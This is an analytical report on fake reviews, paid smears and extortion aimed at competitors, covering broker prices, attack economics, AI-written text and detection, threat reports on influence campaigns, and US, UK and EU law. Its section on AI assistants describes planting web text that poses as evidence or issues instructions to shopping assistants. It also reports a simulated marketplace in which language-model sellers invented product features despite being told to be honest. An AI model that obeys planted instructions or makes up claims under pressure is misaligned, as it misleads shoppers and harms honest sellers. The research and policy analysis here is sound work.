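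A year later, in June 2026, Amazon and the BBB won a judgment in King County, very likely against ReviewServiceUSA rather than Skitsolutionbd. The judge permanently barred a broker from selling fake reviews, ordered the transfer of its domains and awarded the plaintiffs their legal fees. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), which announced the result, did not name the broker but called the case Amazon's first joint lawsuit in its campaign against brokers. Amazon describes its July 2024 suit with the BBB against ReviewServiceUSA in the same way. When it announced that suit, Amazon accused ReviewServiceUSA of trying to sell positive reviews, so the judgment is evidence about the trade in positive reviews and does not settle the allegations about attacks in the Skitsolutionbd case.

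### Prices, and what they mean for an attack

Prices for fake reviews vary widely. In an undercover investigation for Which?, *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, Walsh found brokers selling reviews for as little as £4 and hundreds of businesses buying five-star reviews. Amazon said that Bigboostup charged $60 for a single review.

The most detailed price list comes from Amazon's 2026 suit against the operator of two websites, both now inactive. Amazon alleged that he and others used customer accounts they controlled to buy products and write five-star reviews, according to the ABA Journal's *Amazon sues review-selling websites, alleging fake online reviews*. beBOLD Digital, an agency that advises Amazon sellers, published the prices in *Amazon Exposes Paid Review Pricing in New Lawsuit*.

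| What was for sale | Advertised or alleged price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One review, cheapest broker in the Which? investigation | £4 | Walsh |
| Reviews from Bigboostup | $60 for one, $2,680 for 50 (about $54 each) | Tech.co |
| Verified Amazon review | $30, or $25 in orders of more than 100 | beBOLD Digital |
| Amazon star rating without text | from $18 | beBOLD Digital |
| Question and answer on a product page | $7 | beBOLD Digital |
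| "Helpful" vote, bought in bulk | from $0.55 | beBOLD Digital |

In the earlier example, 20 fake negative reviews took 200 sales from the victim, each worth $10 in profit. If a negative review costs as much as the $30 verified review in the table, the attack costs $600. In a market of four sellers, the attack brings in about $667, so the attacker still profits. In a market of five, it brings in $500, so the attacker loses money even if never caught.

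At £4 a review, the same 20 cost £80, or a little over $100, and the attack is profitable even with ten sellers, provided the expected penalty is small. Reviews on Google Maps don't require a purchase, which keeps their price down, and many of the businesses listed there have only a few competitors nearby. A local restaurant or contractor may therefore be a more tempting target than a typical Amazon seller. Foran (2026) reports in *Did these high-profile Hollywood celebrities really provide online reviews*, an article about suspicious reviews of a Toronto window company, that review rings abroad sell positive reviews to businesses that want to help themselves and negative ones to businesses that want to hurt their competitors.

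### False complaints and demands for money

Some brokers sell the removal of reviews. Amazon accused the operators of a vote-selling website of offering "Down Votes", which meant clicking the "Report" button beside negative reviews on a client's product page in the hope that Amazon would take them down and the client's rating would rise. Choice, an Australian consumer organisation, reports that some companies instead offer customers incentives to remove negative reviews.

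An attacker can also complain about a competitor's whole listing. A successful complaint stops every sale, while a negative review only puts off some buyers. Copyright notices are attractive for this because American law generally protects a platform from liability for hosting material if it removes the material promptly after a proper notice. The target can object, but the law then has the platform wait at least ten business days, or about two weeks, before restoring the material. A product that sells 20 units a day would lose 280 sales in that time, even if its seller objected immediately.

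Unlike a review, a formal notice needs a complainant who claims to hold some right, so a false one usually involves impersonation or an invalid registration, as prosecutors alleged in the Seattle case and Amazon alleged in its trademark suits. Investigators can start with the name on the notice to find whoever filed it, but they must then link the filer to any merchant who ordered it.

The Consumers Council of Canada recounts a case of extortion in which a client posted a very negative review of a Toronto contractor who had done the job well, then asked for $1,000 to delete it. The Canadian broadcaster CBC found web firms that seemed to be running a more organised version on Google, posting negative comments about businesses and then offering to get them taken down (Price, 2021, *CBC Investigation*).

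Extortion can be profitable where sabotage would not be. In the example above, the victim loses $2,000 in profit if it also earns $10 on each sale. A competitor in a market of ten sellers gains only a ninth of that, but an extortionist can demand almost the full $2,000, however many sellers there are. Paying may cost the victim less than the attack would, although the extortionist can demand money again.

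The demand is also useful evidence, because the Toronto client had to reveal who he was to collect the money. An attacker working for a competitor never needs to do that. The web firms are harder to judge, because an honest reputation-repair firm would also look for businesses with new negative reviews. Proving extortion would require linking the firm to the accounts that posted the reviews.

### How much of the trade targets competitors

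Merchants' accounts show how hard it is to trace a fake review to whoever commissioned it. In a post on Amazon's seller forum, *Report of Unethical Practices*, a seller accuses the manager of a competing brand of emailing a customer to offer $5 for buying the brand's own product and $20 for a one-star review of a competing product. If the email is genuine, it is much better evidence than most victims get. But anyone can write an email in a competitor's name, so the claim remains an allegation until somebody confirms who sent it.

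In *Malicious attacks from competitors*, another seller had two new products on Amazon's British site that had not yet sold. On 8 June 2025 one account gave both products one star. Amazon did not start receiving the stock until 23 June, so the reviews were almost certainly fake. All the account's other reviews gave five stars, also without a verified purchase, which might suggest a hired account. The seller concluded that a competitor was obviously responsible. That suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence does not show who ran or hired the account.

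The lawsuits don't fill this gap. Amazon, Google and their lawyers have described about 14 cases against review brokers since 2024, and only the three against Bigboostup, Skitsolutionbd and the network of 75 domains involve an offer of negative reviews. In their public accounts of those three cases, they don't name any merchant who ordered an attack. Taking over a broker's domain shuts down its site without identifying its customers.

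In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, a research and advocacy group, Osborne (2026) describes a different kind of harm. When competitors buy praise, she argues, honest sellers lose out, have no recourse, and are then tempted to buy fake reviews themselves. If ten sellers each buy 20 reviews at $30 each, they spend $6,000 in total and may all end up where they started in the rankings, even if none of them posts anything against a competitor.

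Osborne also asks whether platforms have a financial interest in letting the trade continue. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in allowing fake reviews to remain, but it has made no finding against the company. The question is fair, since a platform that takes a commission on each sale earns money from sales that fake praise brings in. The concern applies less to attacks, which can drive shoppers away altogether.

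The known trade consists mostly of firms buying praise for themselves. Attacks may be more common than they look, because brokers have little reason to keep public records of them and the main studies were not designed to find them. The study by He and colleagues, for example, recorded sellers who were asking for five-star reviews, so it could not have found merchants who paid for one-star reviews of another seller's product.

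## What language models made cheaper, and what they did not

The cost of each fake post, c in the formula for when an attack is profitable, covers both writing the post and publishing it from an account that looks genuine. Language models have made the writing almost free but have reduced the cost of publishing much less.

### What the words cost

AI companies charge for text by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and reviews use few tokens. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) found that a random sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products averaged 30 words each. A 33-word review comes to about 45 tokens.

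The table shows the cost of a thousand such reviews, based on two of the OpenAI prices that Lerman and colleagues list. The cost also includes 1,000 tokens of instructions and product details for each review, a figure that is a guess.

| | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | GPT-4o mini, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Output price per 1,000 tokens | $0.03 | $0.0006 |
| Output for 1,000 reviews | $1.35 | about $0.03 |
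| Input price per 1,000 tokens | $0.01 | $0.00015 |
| Instructions for 1,000 reviews | $10 | $0.15 |
| Total | $11.35 | about $0.18 |

Newer models do not always cost less. OpenAI charged 20 times as much for output from o1-mini, which it released in September 2024, as for output from GPT-4o mini. But even at a hundred times GPT-4o mini's prices, the thousand reviews would cost only about $18, so a sponsor would hardly notice the difference. This may be why Lerman and colleagues link shifts in Trustpilot ratings to the release of new models and not to price cuts.

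Suppose a hired writer earns $12 an hour and spends five minutes on each review. A thousand reviews then cost $1,000 in wages, and a model saves nearly all of it. The saving on a small attack is modest. In the earlier example of 20 reviews at $10 each, saving a dollar of writing per review lowers the total from $200 to about $180. Not counting any penalty, the attack is now profitable in markets of up to twelve sellers, up from ten.

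Brokers' prices also suggest that writing was never the main expense. In the price list that beBOLD Digital published from Amazon's 2026 lawsuit, a star rating without text cost from $18, while a verified review cost $25 in bulk. On those figures, the writing accounted for at most 30 percent of the price. The true share may be lower, since brokers can charge extra for a written review because it is worth more to the customer.

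Models save much more on smear articles, which take longer to write. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of about 70 fake news sites that used the company's Claude models to produce political stories. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. At two hours per article, one person would need about nine years of full-time work to write them, not counting translation. A sponsor can now smear a competitor in a country whose language he does not speak without hiring a writer there.

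### What stayed expensive

People who misuse AI typically combine it with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. A model can invent a customer's name and opinions in a second, but it cannot supply a working phone number or a history of ordinary purchases. Iranian propagandists whom Anthropic banned in 2026 needed foreign phone numbers to register for Claude.

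A new account also may not be much use at first. One Turkish company built a system that controlled more than 1,000 fake accounts on X and made each one look active for a while before using it in a campaign. That waiting time costs money, which is lost if the platform closes the account.

Language models help attackers least with verified reviews, because the attacker still has to buy the product. Any large increase in machine-written attacks should therefore appear mainly on sites that don't require a purchase to leave a review, such as Trustpilot and Google Maps.

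The risk of rushing is harder to express in money. A sponsor who wants results this month has to publish quickly, and sudden bursts of activity stand out. The operators of the 70 fake news sites registered their domains within ten weeks and created most of their commenting accounts in two months. On 11 September 2025, their sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, and Anthropic spotted the coordination.

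Models help with some of this work. The Turkish company used Claude to build the dashboards that ran its accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably employees of a private Chinese technology company, who asked for code to automate logins and manage activity on several platforms. A few years ago both groups would have needed more programmers. As models get better at running software by themselves, the labour cost of managing fake accounts will probably keep falling, leaving the accounts as the main expense. Accounts can be short-lived, and X appears to have suspended every account in one set that OpenAI examined, without waiting for OpenAI's findings.

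### Telling machine-written reviews from real ones

Meng and colleagues tested whether shoppers can recognise machine-written reviews. They took 25 real reviews from their Amazon sample and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 fake ones. They gave the model product details and asked it to imitate habits they had found in real reviews, including casual language and occasional mistakes. The fake reviews averaged 66 words and the real ones 36, but with so few reviews the difference was not statistically significant.

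The researchers recruited 300 people in the United Kingdom, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 288. Each participant read all 50 reviews in random order, judged whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said how confident they were. Participants did not see who had posted a review or what else that account had written.

The participants were right 50.8 percent of the time, about what they would have scored by guessing. They flagged 35.8 percent of the fake reviews as fake, but also 34.2 percent of the real ones. Their average confidence was 67 percent, and the more confident participants did no better than the rest.

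Seven language models near the top of a public ranking in March 2025 did even worse. On average they caught about 9 percent of the fakes and flagged about 17 percent of the real reviews as fake. If a site had equal numbers of real and fake reviews and deleted everything these models flagged, it would lose almost two real reviews for every fake it removed. Grok-3 classed every review as real. The o1 model had written all 25 fakes itself, and in three attempts at each, it detected only one of them, on a single attempt.

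These scores are a poor guide to what a platform could achieve now, because Meng and colleagues used a simple prompt without training any model for the task, and today's models are much stronger. But even a better model has only about 30 words to work with. Watermarks, statistical patterns that an AI company can build into its model's output, did not work on text that short when Meng and colleagues wrote.

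The mistakes people made would help a firm attacking a competitor. Participants were much more likely to call a review fake if it gave a high rating, whether it was fake or not. As a result, they caught fake praise fairly often but tended to believe fake complaints. Shoppers who think this way will doubt a competitor's honest five-star reviews and trust a false one-star review. The evidence is thin, however. The 25 fakes averaged 3.9 stars, so only a few can have been negative, and all 25 came from one model and covered one product category.

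The participants had to say whether a machine wrote the text, but a victim needs to know whether the review is honest. A real customer may ask ChatGPT to tidy up a justified complaint, while the shoppers in Amazon's refund trade have often written their dishonest praise themselves.

### Detectors that look beyond the text

A platform has much more information about a review than its readers do. *JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that the Chinese online retailer JD.com uses on its site. Given a suspicious review, the detector finds the 25 most similar ones from the past 30 days, comparing pictures as well as text. It then adds the accounts, devices and internet addresses behind those reviews, and other reviews that came from the same sources at around the same time. A language model uses these connections to produce a risk score and a written explanation for JD's inspectors.

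Lu and colleagues tested the detector on 300,000 JD reviews. It caught 90.1 percent of the deceptive ones, and 98.8 percent of the reviews it flagged were deceptive. JD's existing system scored 83.0 and 95.3 percent. Performance fell more when the researchers removed the accounts, devices and addresses than when they removed the related reviews. This fits the cost argument, because an attacker can get a thousand differently worded reviews for a few cents but may have to post them all from the same few devices.

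These scores call for some caution because Lu and colleagues do not explain how they determined which reviews were deceptive. If the labels came from JD's inspectors or older systems, the 90 percent detection rate applies only to fakes that JD could already find. The detector may also do worse on another company's data. FraudSquad, which other researchers built to detect AI-written reviews, caught only 60.1 percent of the deceptive reviews in this test, even after training on JD's data.

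The detector's flags are also less reliable when fakes are rarer than they were in the test. If half of the test reviews were deceptive, the published scores imply that the detector wrongly flags about 1.1 percent of genuine reviews. JD receives more than 1.5 million reviews a day. If 2 percent of them were deceptive, the detector would catch about 27,000 fakes a day and wrongly flag about 16,000 genuine reviews, so more than a third of the flagged reviews would be genuine. JD reduces this problem by running the detector only when review statistics look abnormal or an inspector asks for a check, but three or four false complaints about a small merchant may not make the statistics look abnormal.

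Lu and colleagues mainly describe merchants using deception to promote their own products, and they give no separate score for attacks on competitors. Their method could show that 20 apparent customers in an attack shared one device, but JD would still need a payment or a message linking the device's owner to a sponsor.

### The £50 smear campaign

The best-known figure for the price of an AI-assisted smear comes from Juliet Young, a partner at Schillings, a London law firm and reputation consultancy. She said that campaigns "can be started with as little as £50", along with an internet connection, some technical skill and a motive, according to City AM's *Businesses face wave of AI smear campaigns*. Davis's *AI-powered smear campaigns pose mounting risk to corporate reputation*, written for an insurance magazine, changes this to "less than £50".

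A campaign could plausibly start for £50, which would buy 12 fake reviews from the cheapest broker that Which? found, or more machine-written text than anyone could read. Making a campaign work is much harder than starting one. Mengniu's brand manager spent about $41,000 in 2010, roughly 600 times as much, on bloggers and writers who reached a large audience. In the interview, Young did not describe a £50 campaign or say what one achieved.

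Schillings also told City AM that smear campaigns against successful businesses and individuals had risen by 150 percent in three years. The figure comes from the firm's own data and has no starting number, and a firm that wins more clients will see more smears even if the total stays the same. Schillings also profits when companies worry about smears, because it sells the investigations and legal work it recommends in response. The claim may still be true, and lawyers who handle such cases do see evidence that outsiders don't. Young lists competitors among the usual instigators, along with former employees and activists, but gives no figures for how often each is responsible.

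### Campaigns for hire

AI companies can see what their customers ask for before anything appears online. Their threat reports describe several commercial firms that ran deceptive campaigns.

Anthropic traced the 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The network took opposing political positions in different places, apparently depending on who was paying. It had about 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 others to comment on the stories. The Turkish company, BBS Bilisim, sold access to a system for manipulating elections in Malaysia, and its operators invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. In the Philippines, a marketing company called Comm&Sense used ChatGPT to write thousands of short comments, most in praise of President Marcos or against his vice-president, according to OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025).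 Earlier, Stoic, a political marketing and business intelligence firm in Tel Aviv, generated articles and comments with OpenAI's models, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

All of these were political campaigns, though some of the operators also had ordinary business clients. A Kenyan marketer asked Claude for political tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look spontaneous. The marketer then used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. Of Anthropic's nine influence cases, this is the closest to fake reviews, but the posts praised the brands without attacking rival ones. Comm&Sense also produced some commercial marketing material, and OpenAI does not suggest that this material was deceptive.

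OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) describes the closest case to a product smear, though its target was political. ChatGPT users generated dozens of critical comments about Reversed Front, a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party, then had the model write a long article claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash. A commercial competitor could use the same method, inventing customer complaints and then using them as evidence for a false news story. The operation's posts as a whole closely followed China's geopolitical interests, and OpenAI found no sign that another game company was involved.

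From late 2025, a group of X accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI linked the accounts to a network of Chinese origin but found no sign that the network had used its models for those posts. It compared the campaign with earlier attacks on Lynas, Appia and USA Rare Earth, three companies that threatened China's dominance in rare earths. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant concluded that those attacks were meant to hurt China's competitors. Here a state appears to have acted on behalf of a national industry, and nobody has shown that a rival company ordered or paid for the posts. OpenAI was the victim and the investigator in its own case, so its account deserves the same caution as any other victim's.

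None of these reports describes one firm attacking a commercial competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, again concerns geopolitical messaging, this time from Russia and Iran. The lack of such cases is weak evidence that AI-written attacks between firms are uncommon. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, and a merchant's request for 20 complaints about a blender would not meet those criteria. Such a request also looks much like an honest customer's, and no AI company can see what a merchant does with a freely downloadable model on his own computer.

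Hiring an agency can hide a sponsor from the AI company as well as from the victim. Anthropic could see the prompts behind the fake news network and identified the agency that ran it, but could not confirm which customers had ordered the stories. It suspected that one or more of them had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda.

Most of these campaigns also failed to find an audience. Few real people reacted to the LKM articles, and no Comm&Sense comment that OpenAI found had more than nine replies, likes or shares. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but leaves open whether they change opinions. A smear on X needs people to share it, whereas a review site shows a false complaint to shoppers already thinking about buying the product. AI-generated text may therefore be more dangerous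 on a page with few reviews than on a social network.

### AI assistants as a new audience

More and more shoppers ask an AI assistant which product to buy, so attackers can now mislead them by manipulating its answers. An assistant may search the web, add the pages it finds to its input and write a summary. Text planted on those pages can act as false evidence, as when several invented customers say that a heater caught fire and the assistant repeats the warning. It can also contain instructions to the assistant, which work if the model fails to separate the text it should summarise from the commands it should follow.

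*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) showed that carefully written web content could lead AI search services, including Bing and Perplexity, to promote an attacker's product and discredit its competitors. The paper also pointed out that every seller has a reason to do this, although the answers get worse for everyone if they all do. Both services have changed since 2024, so the results establish that the attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed now.

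Planted web pages avoid some of the obstacles that language models left in place, such as the need for a customer account or proof of purchase. They do have to appear among the sources the assistant finds, and attackers already work on that. LKM's operators designed their articles to raise their sites' search rankings, and Schillings says that a smear campaign can quickly influence Google's results. Some smears are already written to be processed by software. According to Young, the more sophisticated ones include terms chosen to trigger alerts in the databases that banks use to check their clients. A company could then have trouble getting a loan because of an article that almost nobody has read.

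Language models can also make false product claims without being told to. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated marketplace in which language models wrote listings for competing merchants. Each model knew some of its product's real features and could see the other merchants' listings. Even when instructed to be honest, models under competitive pressure invented features at rates of 63 to 80 percent. The rates were much lower when false claims reduced their sales and a short note prompted them to reconsider after their reputation fell.

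The models in this experiment exaggerated the products they were selling but did not attack rival ones. An honest competitor still loses sales if buyers, or the assistants advising them, compare the listings and believe the invented features. Yang and colleagues used simulated buyers who chose the most appealing listing, and real buyers may be more sceptical. If the same thing happened in a real shop, a merchant could gain from a lie after explicitly telling the model to be truthful, and an investigator would not find anyone who had ordered the lie.

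Attacks through assistants are also harder for the victim to notice. A merchant can read a false one-star review and complain about it, but an assistant's answer normally appears only to the person who asked. Unless that person passes it on, the merchant sees only a lost sale. If the answer cites its sources, a merchant who learns of it can find the planted page, but still has to work out who paid for it.

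## Government rules against fake reviews and impersonation since 2024

A government agency can demand payment records and emails that a victim never sees. In the United States, that agency is usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Since 21 October 2024, the FTC has also had a rule specifically for reviews. The rule covers firms that pay for one-star reviews of a competitor, but the FTC wrote it mainly to address fake praise. The first two companies it accused of breaking the rule had allegedly praised themselves.

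### What the American review rule bans

Some provisions protect only a firm's own customers from being misled about that firm, while others also cover what the firm does to other parties. The table summarises the text that the FTC attached to its *Warning Letter* (2025).

| Provision | What it bans | Does it cover attacks on a competitor? |
|---|---|---|
| § 465.2(a) | Writing, creating or selling fake reviews or testimonials | Yes |
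| § 465.2(b) | Buying fake reviews, or spreading fake testimonials, about the firm or products it sells | Only if the firm also sells the competitor's product |
| § 465.2(c) | Getting fake reviews of the firm or products it sells from staff, agents or their close relatives | Only if the firm also sells the competitor's product |
| § 465.4 | Paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative | Yes |
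| § 465.5 | Reviews and testimonials by insiders who hide their connection to the firm | Generally no |
| § 465.6 | Presenting a review site or organisation that the firm controls as independent | Yes, if it also covers the firm's own type of product |
| § 465.7 | Using threats or false accusations to suppress a review, or hiding negative reviews while claiming to show them all | Only threats or accusations against a reviewer |
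| § 465.8 | Selling or buying fake followers, views or likes to exaggerate someone's influence | Not directly |

The FTC had planned to ban sellers from moving reviews of one product to a substantially different one. It dropped the ban and left § 465.3 empty because it could not settle objections to the definition of "substantially different."

The FTC's rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation on a site or platform that collects and displays such evaluations, including a star rating without text. It defines a testimonial as an advertising message. Most smear content fits neither definition. If someone in the United States repeated the 2010 campaign against Yili's milk, the review provisions would not cover the invented press releases and blog posts, and the FTC would have to rely on Section 5 of the FTC Act.

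### Buying one-star reviews of a competitor

A firm that writes fake one-star reviews breaks § 465.2(a), and so does a broker who sells them. But the provision on buying fake reviews, § 465.2(b), applies only to reviews of the buyer's own business or of products it sells. It would cover a shop that stocks two brands of kettle and buys fake negative reviews of one, but not a kettle maker that buys such reviews of a competitor's product.

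Section 465.4 fills that gap by banning businesses from paying for reviews that must express a particular sentiment, "whether positive or negative", about any product or business. It therefore covers a kettle maker that pays for 20 one-star reviews of a competitor's kettle, and a firm that buys fake praise for a competitor to get that competitor suspended.

Under § 465.4, the FTC does not have to show that purchased reviews were false or that the buyer knew they were. Paying a genuine customer who hated the product would break the rule if the payment depended on a negative review. To collect a civil penalty, however, the FTC must prove that the buyer actually knew its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it, or that the circumstances fairly imply this knowledge, as the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) explains. A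 merchant who ordered 20 one-star reviews would struggle to claim he thought this was honest. He might claim he had never heard of the rule, but that would be much harder after a warning letter.

While the FTC was drafting the rule, a member of the public worried that competitors might plant fake reviews to make a firm look guilty. The FTC replied that the targeted firm would not be liable under § 465.2(a), because it had neither written nor bought the reviews, and that the competitor "might be liable" under the FTC Act. This answer was cautious, because § 465.2(a) bans writing fake reviews of any business, including a competitor's.

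The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). It would normally have risen with inflation in 2026, but OMB told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the 2025 amounts, because a government shutdown had stopped the collection of the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation. Courts decide how to count violations and can set much lower penalties.

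The size of the penalty is less of a problem than finding the person who should pay it. In the earlier example with two sellers, an attack of 20 fake reviews earned the attacker a profit of $1,800 before any penalty. If a court counted each review as a violation and imposed the maximum penalty, the attacker would owe about $1.06 million. A roughly 1 in 590 chance of paying that would cancel the expected profit. If the court imposed a hundredth of the maximum, the chance would have to be about 17 percent.

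### The first cases

On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, its first public action under the rule, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. The letter's sample accusation is that a company paid employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. The FTC then announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as making children taller. They allegedly rewarded customers for five-star reviews, had employees post fake ones, and used invented social media profiles to praise the product on the company's own pages, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *Seeing Stars*.

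The largest case began on 11 May 2026, when Illinois and the Justice Department, acting on an FTC referral, sued Premium Home Service and its owner, Yosef Bernath. United States and Illinois' *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that the Chicago-area company posed online as thousands of local repair firms. Customers who called an "electrician" near their home reached a call centre, usually abroad, which charged them and then looked for someone to do the job. One Texan who went to the firm's address to demand a refund found a donut shop. According to the complaint, the company has deceived well over 100,000 customers since 2018 and taken in tens of millions of dollars.

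Fake reviews made these invented firms look established. A reviewer named "Lance Smith" gave five stars to 29 of them, in cities across the country, around January 2024. One of the company's replies thanked him as "James". Other reviewers used other people's photographs, including one of a professor in North Carolina. Of 42 reviews of a duct-cleaning firm supposedly in Pennsylvania, 16 came from accounts with email addresses linked to Peru, Thailand and Kenya.

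None of this involved fake reviews of a competitor. The invented repair firms still allegedly harmed real ones by taking their customers, which one FTC commissioner stressed in supporting the suit (Meador (2026), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*). The TruHeight case also involved a company praising itself. The ten warned companies remain anonymous, so one of them could conceivably have attacked a competitor, but the FTC has not indicated that any did.

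As usual with paid positive reviews, the beneficiary was easy to identify, because every fake review promoted a business whose phone number led back to Premium Home Service. Investigators could check reviewers' names against its customer database, and the defendants admitted using outside firms to write or change reviews and knowing that some reviews did not come from customers. Even with these leads, the lawsuit came more than two years after the FTC's formal demand for information in February 2024. The company allegedly kept faking reviews after receiving the demand.

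### Rytr and the makers of writing tools

Before the review rule took effect, the FTC tried to hold Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, responsible for supplying the text of reviews. The assistant had more than 40 functions, from emails to song lyrics. One, "Testimonial & Review", produced a review from a few keywords or a product title. Subscribers could generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month.

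The FTC filed a complaint against Rytr in September 2024. It alleged that Rytr's tool added specific details unrelated to anything the user had entered, so the reviews would almost certainly be false if posted. According to the FTC, one subscriber had generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in a single month, and another had generated more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. The FTC called this an unfair practice. It also accused Rytr of giving customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, a legal theory that makes a supplier liable for equipping others to mislead the public.

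Rytr settled, and the final order was approved that December. It banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose, and required twenty years of compliance reporting, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Using AI for Product Reviews and Testimonials*. The FTC defended the order in a letter to a commenter, arguing that the tool was designed to produce thousands of convincing reviews with almost no input, and that these would not reflect any real customer's experience.

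Two of the commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the tool had an obvious honest use because a customer could ask it for a first draft and correct the mistakes. He pointed out that the complaint identified no published review generated by Rytr. He wrote that the older cases involved suppliers who sold inherently deceptive goods, such as clothing falsely labelled as wool, or who passed false sales claims down a chain. In his view, a supplier of something with both honest and dishonest uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to deceive. Otherwise, the makers of pencils and printers would also be breaking the law. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected to using settlements to advance claims that a court would very probably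 reject.

In December 2025 the FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, withdrew the Rytr order with the company's consent, on the same day it sent the ten warning letters. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House had told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The legal reasoning in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025) closely follows the two dissents. The FTC found that Rytr had not supplied deceptive marketing material, that its tool was not inherently deceptive, and that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that customers were using the reviews illegally. It also found no adequate allegation that the tool had injured consumers or was likely to.

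No court ruled on either position. The FTC reversed itself because its membership and government policy had changed, so the withdrawal is not strong evidence that the original theory was wrong.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, responded that the FTC was putting technology companies' profits ahead of people (*CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr*, 2025). It had earlier joined two other groups in asking for stronger remedies, including a duty on AI companies to restrict what their tools produce when a prompt is clearly meant to break the law (*Coalition Submits Comments to FTC On Generative AI Fake Review Case*, 2024). By contrast, the software industry's trade association, SIIA, feared that the case would have a chilling effect on the whole AI industry (*Letter to FTC on Rytr Order*, 2024).

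Ferguson's objection about published reviews is serious, because an unpublished review deceives nobody. But it is hard to see why an honest customer would need 83,000 draft reviews of moving companies. That figure was in Rytr's own records, and a case based on what the company should have concluded from it might have met Ferguson's test. A limit on reviews per account would also have let honest customers keep using the tool to draft reviews.

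Banning Rytr's tool would not have made attacks much more expensive, since a general chatbot can write reviews for almost nothing. A toolmaker's records may be more useful to investigators than a ban. One Rytr subscriber signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. If he had been attacking a competitor, the same records would have linked his business to the victim.

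### Posing as another business

A separate FTC rule, in force since April 2024, bans posing as a business or government body, or falsely claiming a connection with one. A firm that sends messages in a competitor's name would break this rule, and the FTC can seek the same maximum penalty as under the review rule.

The FTC's impersonation rule, as issued in 2024, does not cover posing as a private individual. A review written under an invented customer's name falls under the review rule instead, but a smear posted on a forum under such a name may fall under neither rule, which leaves only Section 5 of the FTC Act. In March 2024 the FTC proposed extending the impersonation rule to cover posing as an individual, and to cover suppliers who know or have reason to know that a customer will use their goods or services for impersonation. Ferguson's test for toolmakers in the Rytr case was much the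 same as this test for suppliers.

It is also unclear how far the impersonation rule covers posing as a firm that never existed, such as the law firm in the Seattle case. Premium Home Service allegedly made up thousands of businesses, but the United States and Illinois did not rely on the rule in their complaint.

### The British and European bans

The United Kingdom bans fake reviews through the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The European Union bans them through its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which each member state writes into its own law. Both laws differ most from the American rule in what they require of platforms.

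| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2024 | April 2025 | May 2022 |
| Enforcer | FTC, through the courts | Competition and Markets Authority, which can impose fines itself | National authorities |
| Buying fake reviews that attack a competitor | Banned | Banned | Probably banned |
| Platforms that only host reviews | No duty to check them under the review rule | Must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes | Must explain whether and how they check that reviewers are real customers |
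| Maximum fine | $53,088 per violation | £300,000 or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | At least 4 percent of turnover in the countries concerned, in coordinated cross-border cases |

The British ban defines a fake review as one that claims to reflect a genuine experience but does not. The ban applies to positive and negative reviews of any firm's product, so it covers a firm that commissions fake complaints about a competitor. The Act also bans offering fake-review services to traders, which covers review brokers.

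The European directive is less clear about fake reviews that attack competitors. It bans submitting or commissioning false reviews "in order to promote products", which describes praising one's own products better than attacking a rival's. A regulator could reasonably argue that a kettle maker promotes its own kettles by driving buyers away from another brand, or could rely on the directive's general ban on misleading practices. European platforms that claim their reviews come from real customers must also take reasonable steps to check that they do.

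A small British seller with £500,000 in turnover could be fined up to £300,000, because that fixed maximum applies when it is higher than 10 percent of turnover, in this case £50,000. For the same business, EU rules would require a maximum fine of at least about £20,000, although member states can set higher limits.

### Sponsors who are hidden or abroad

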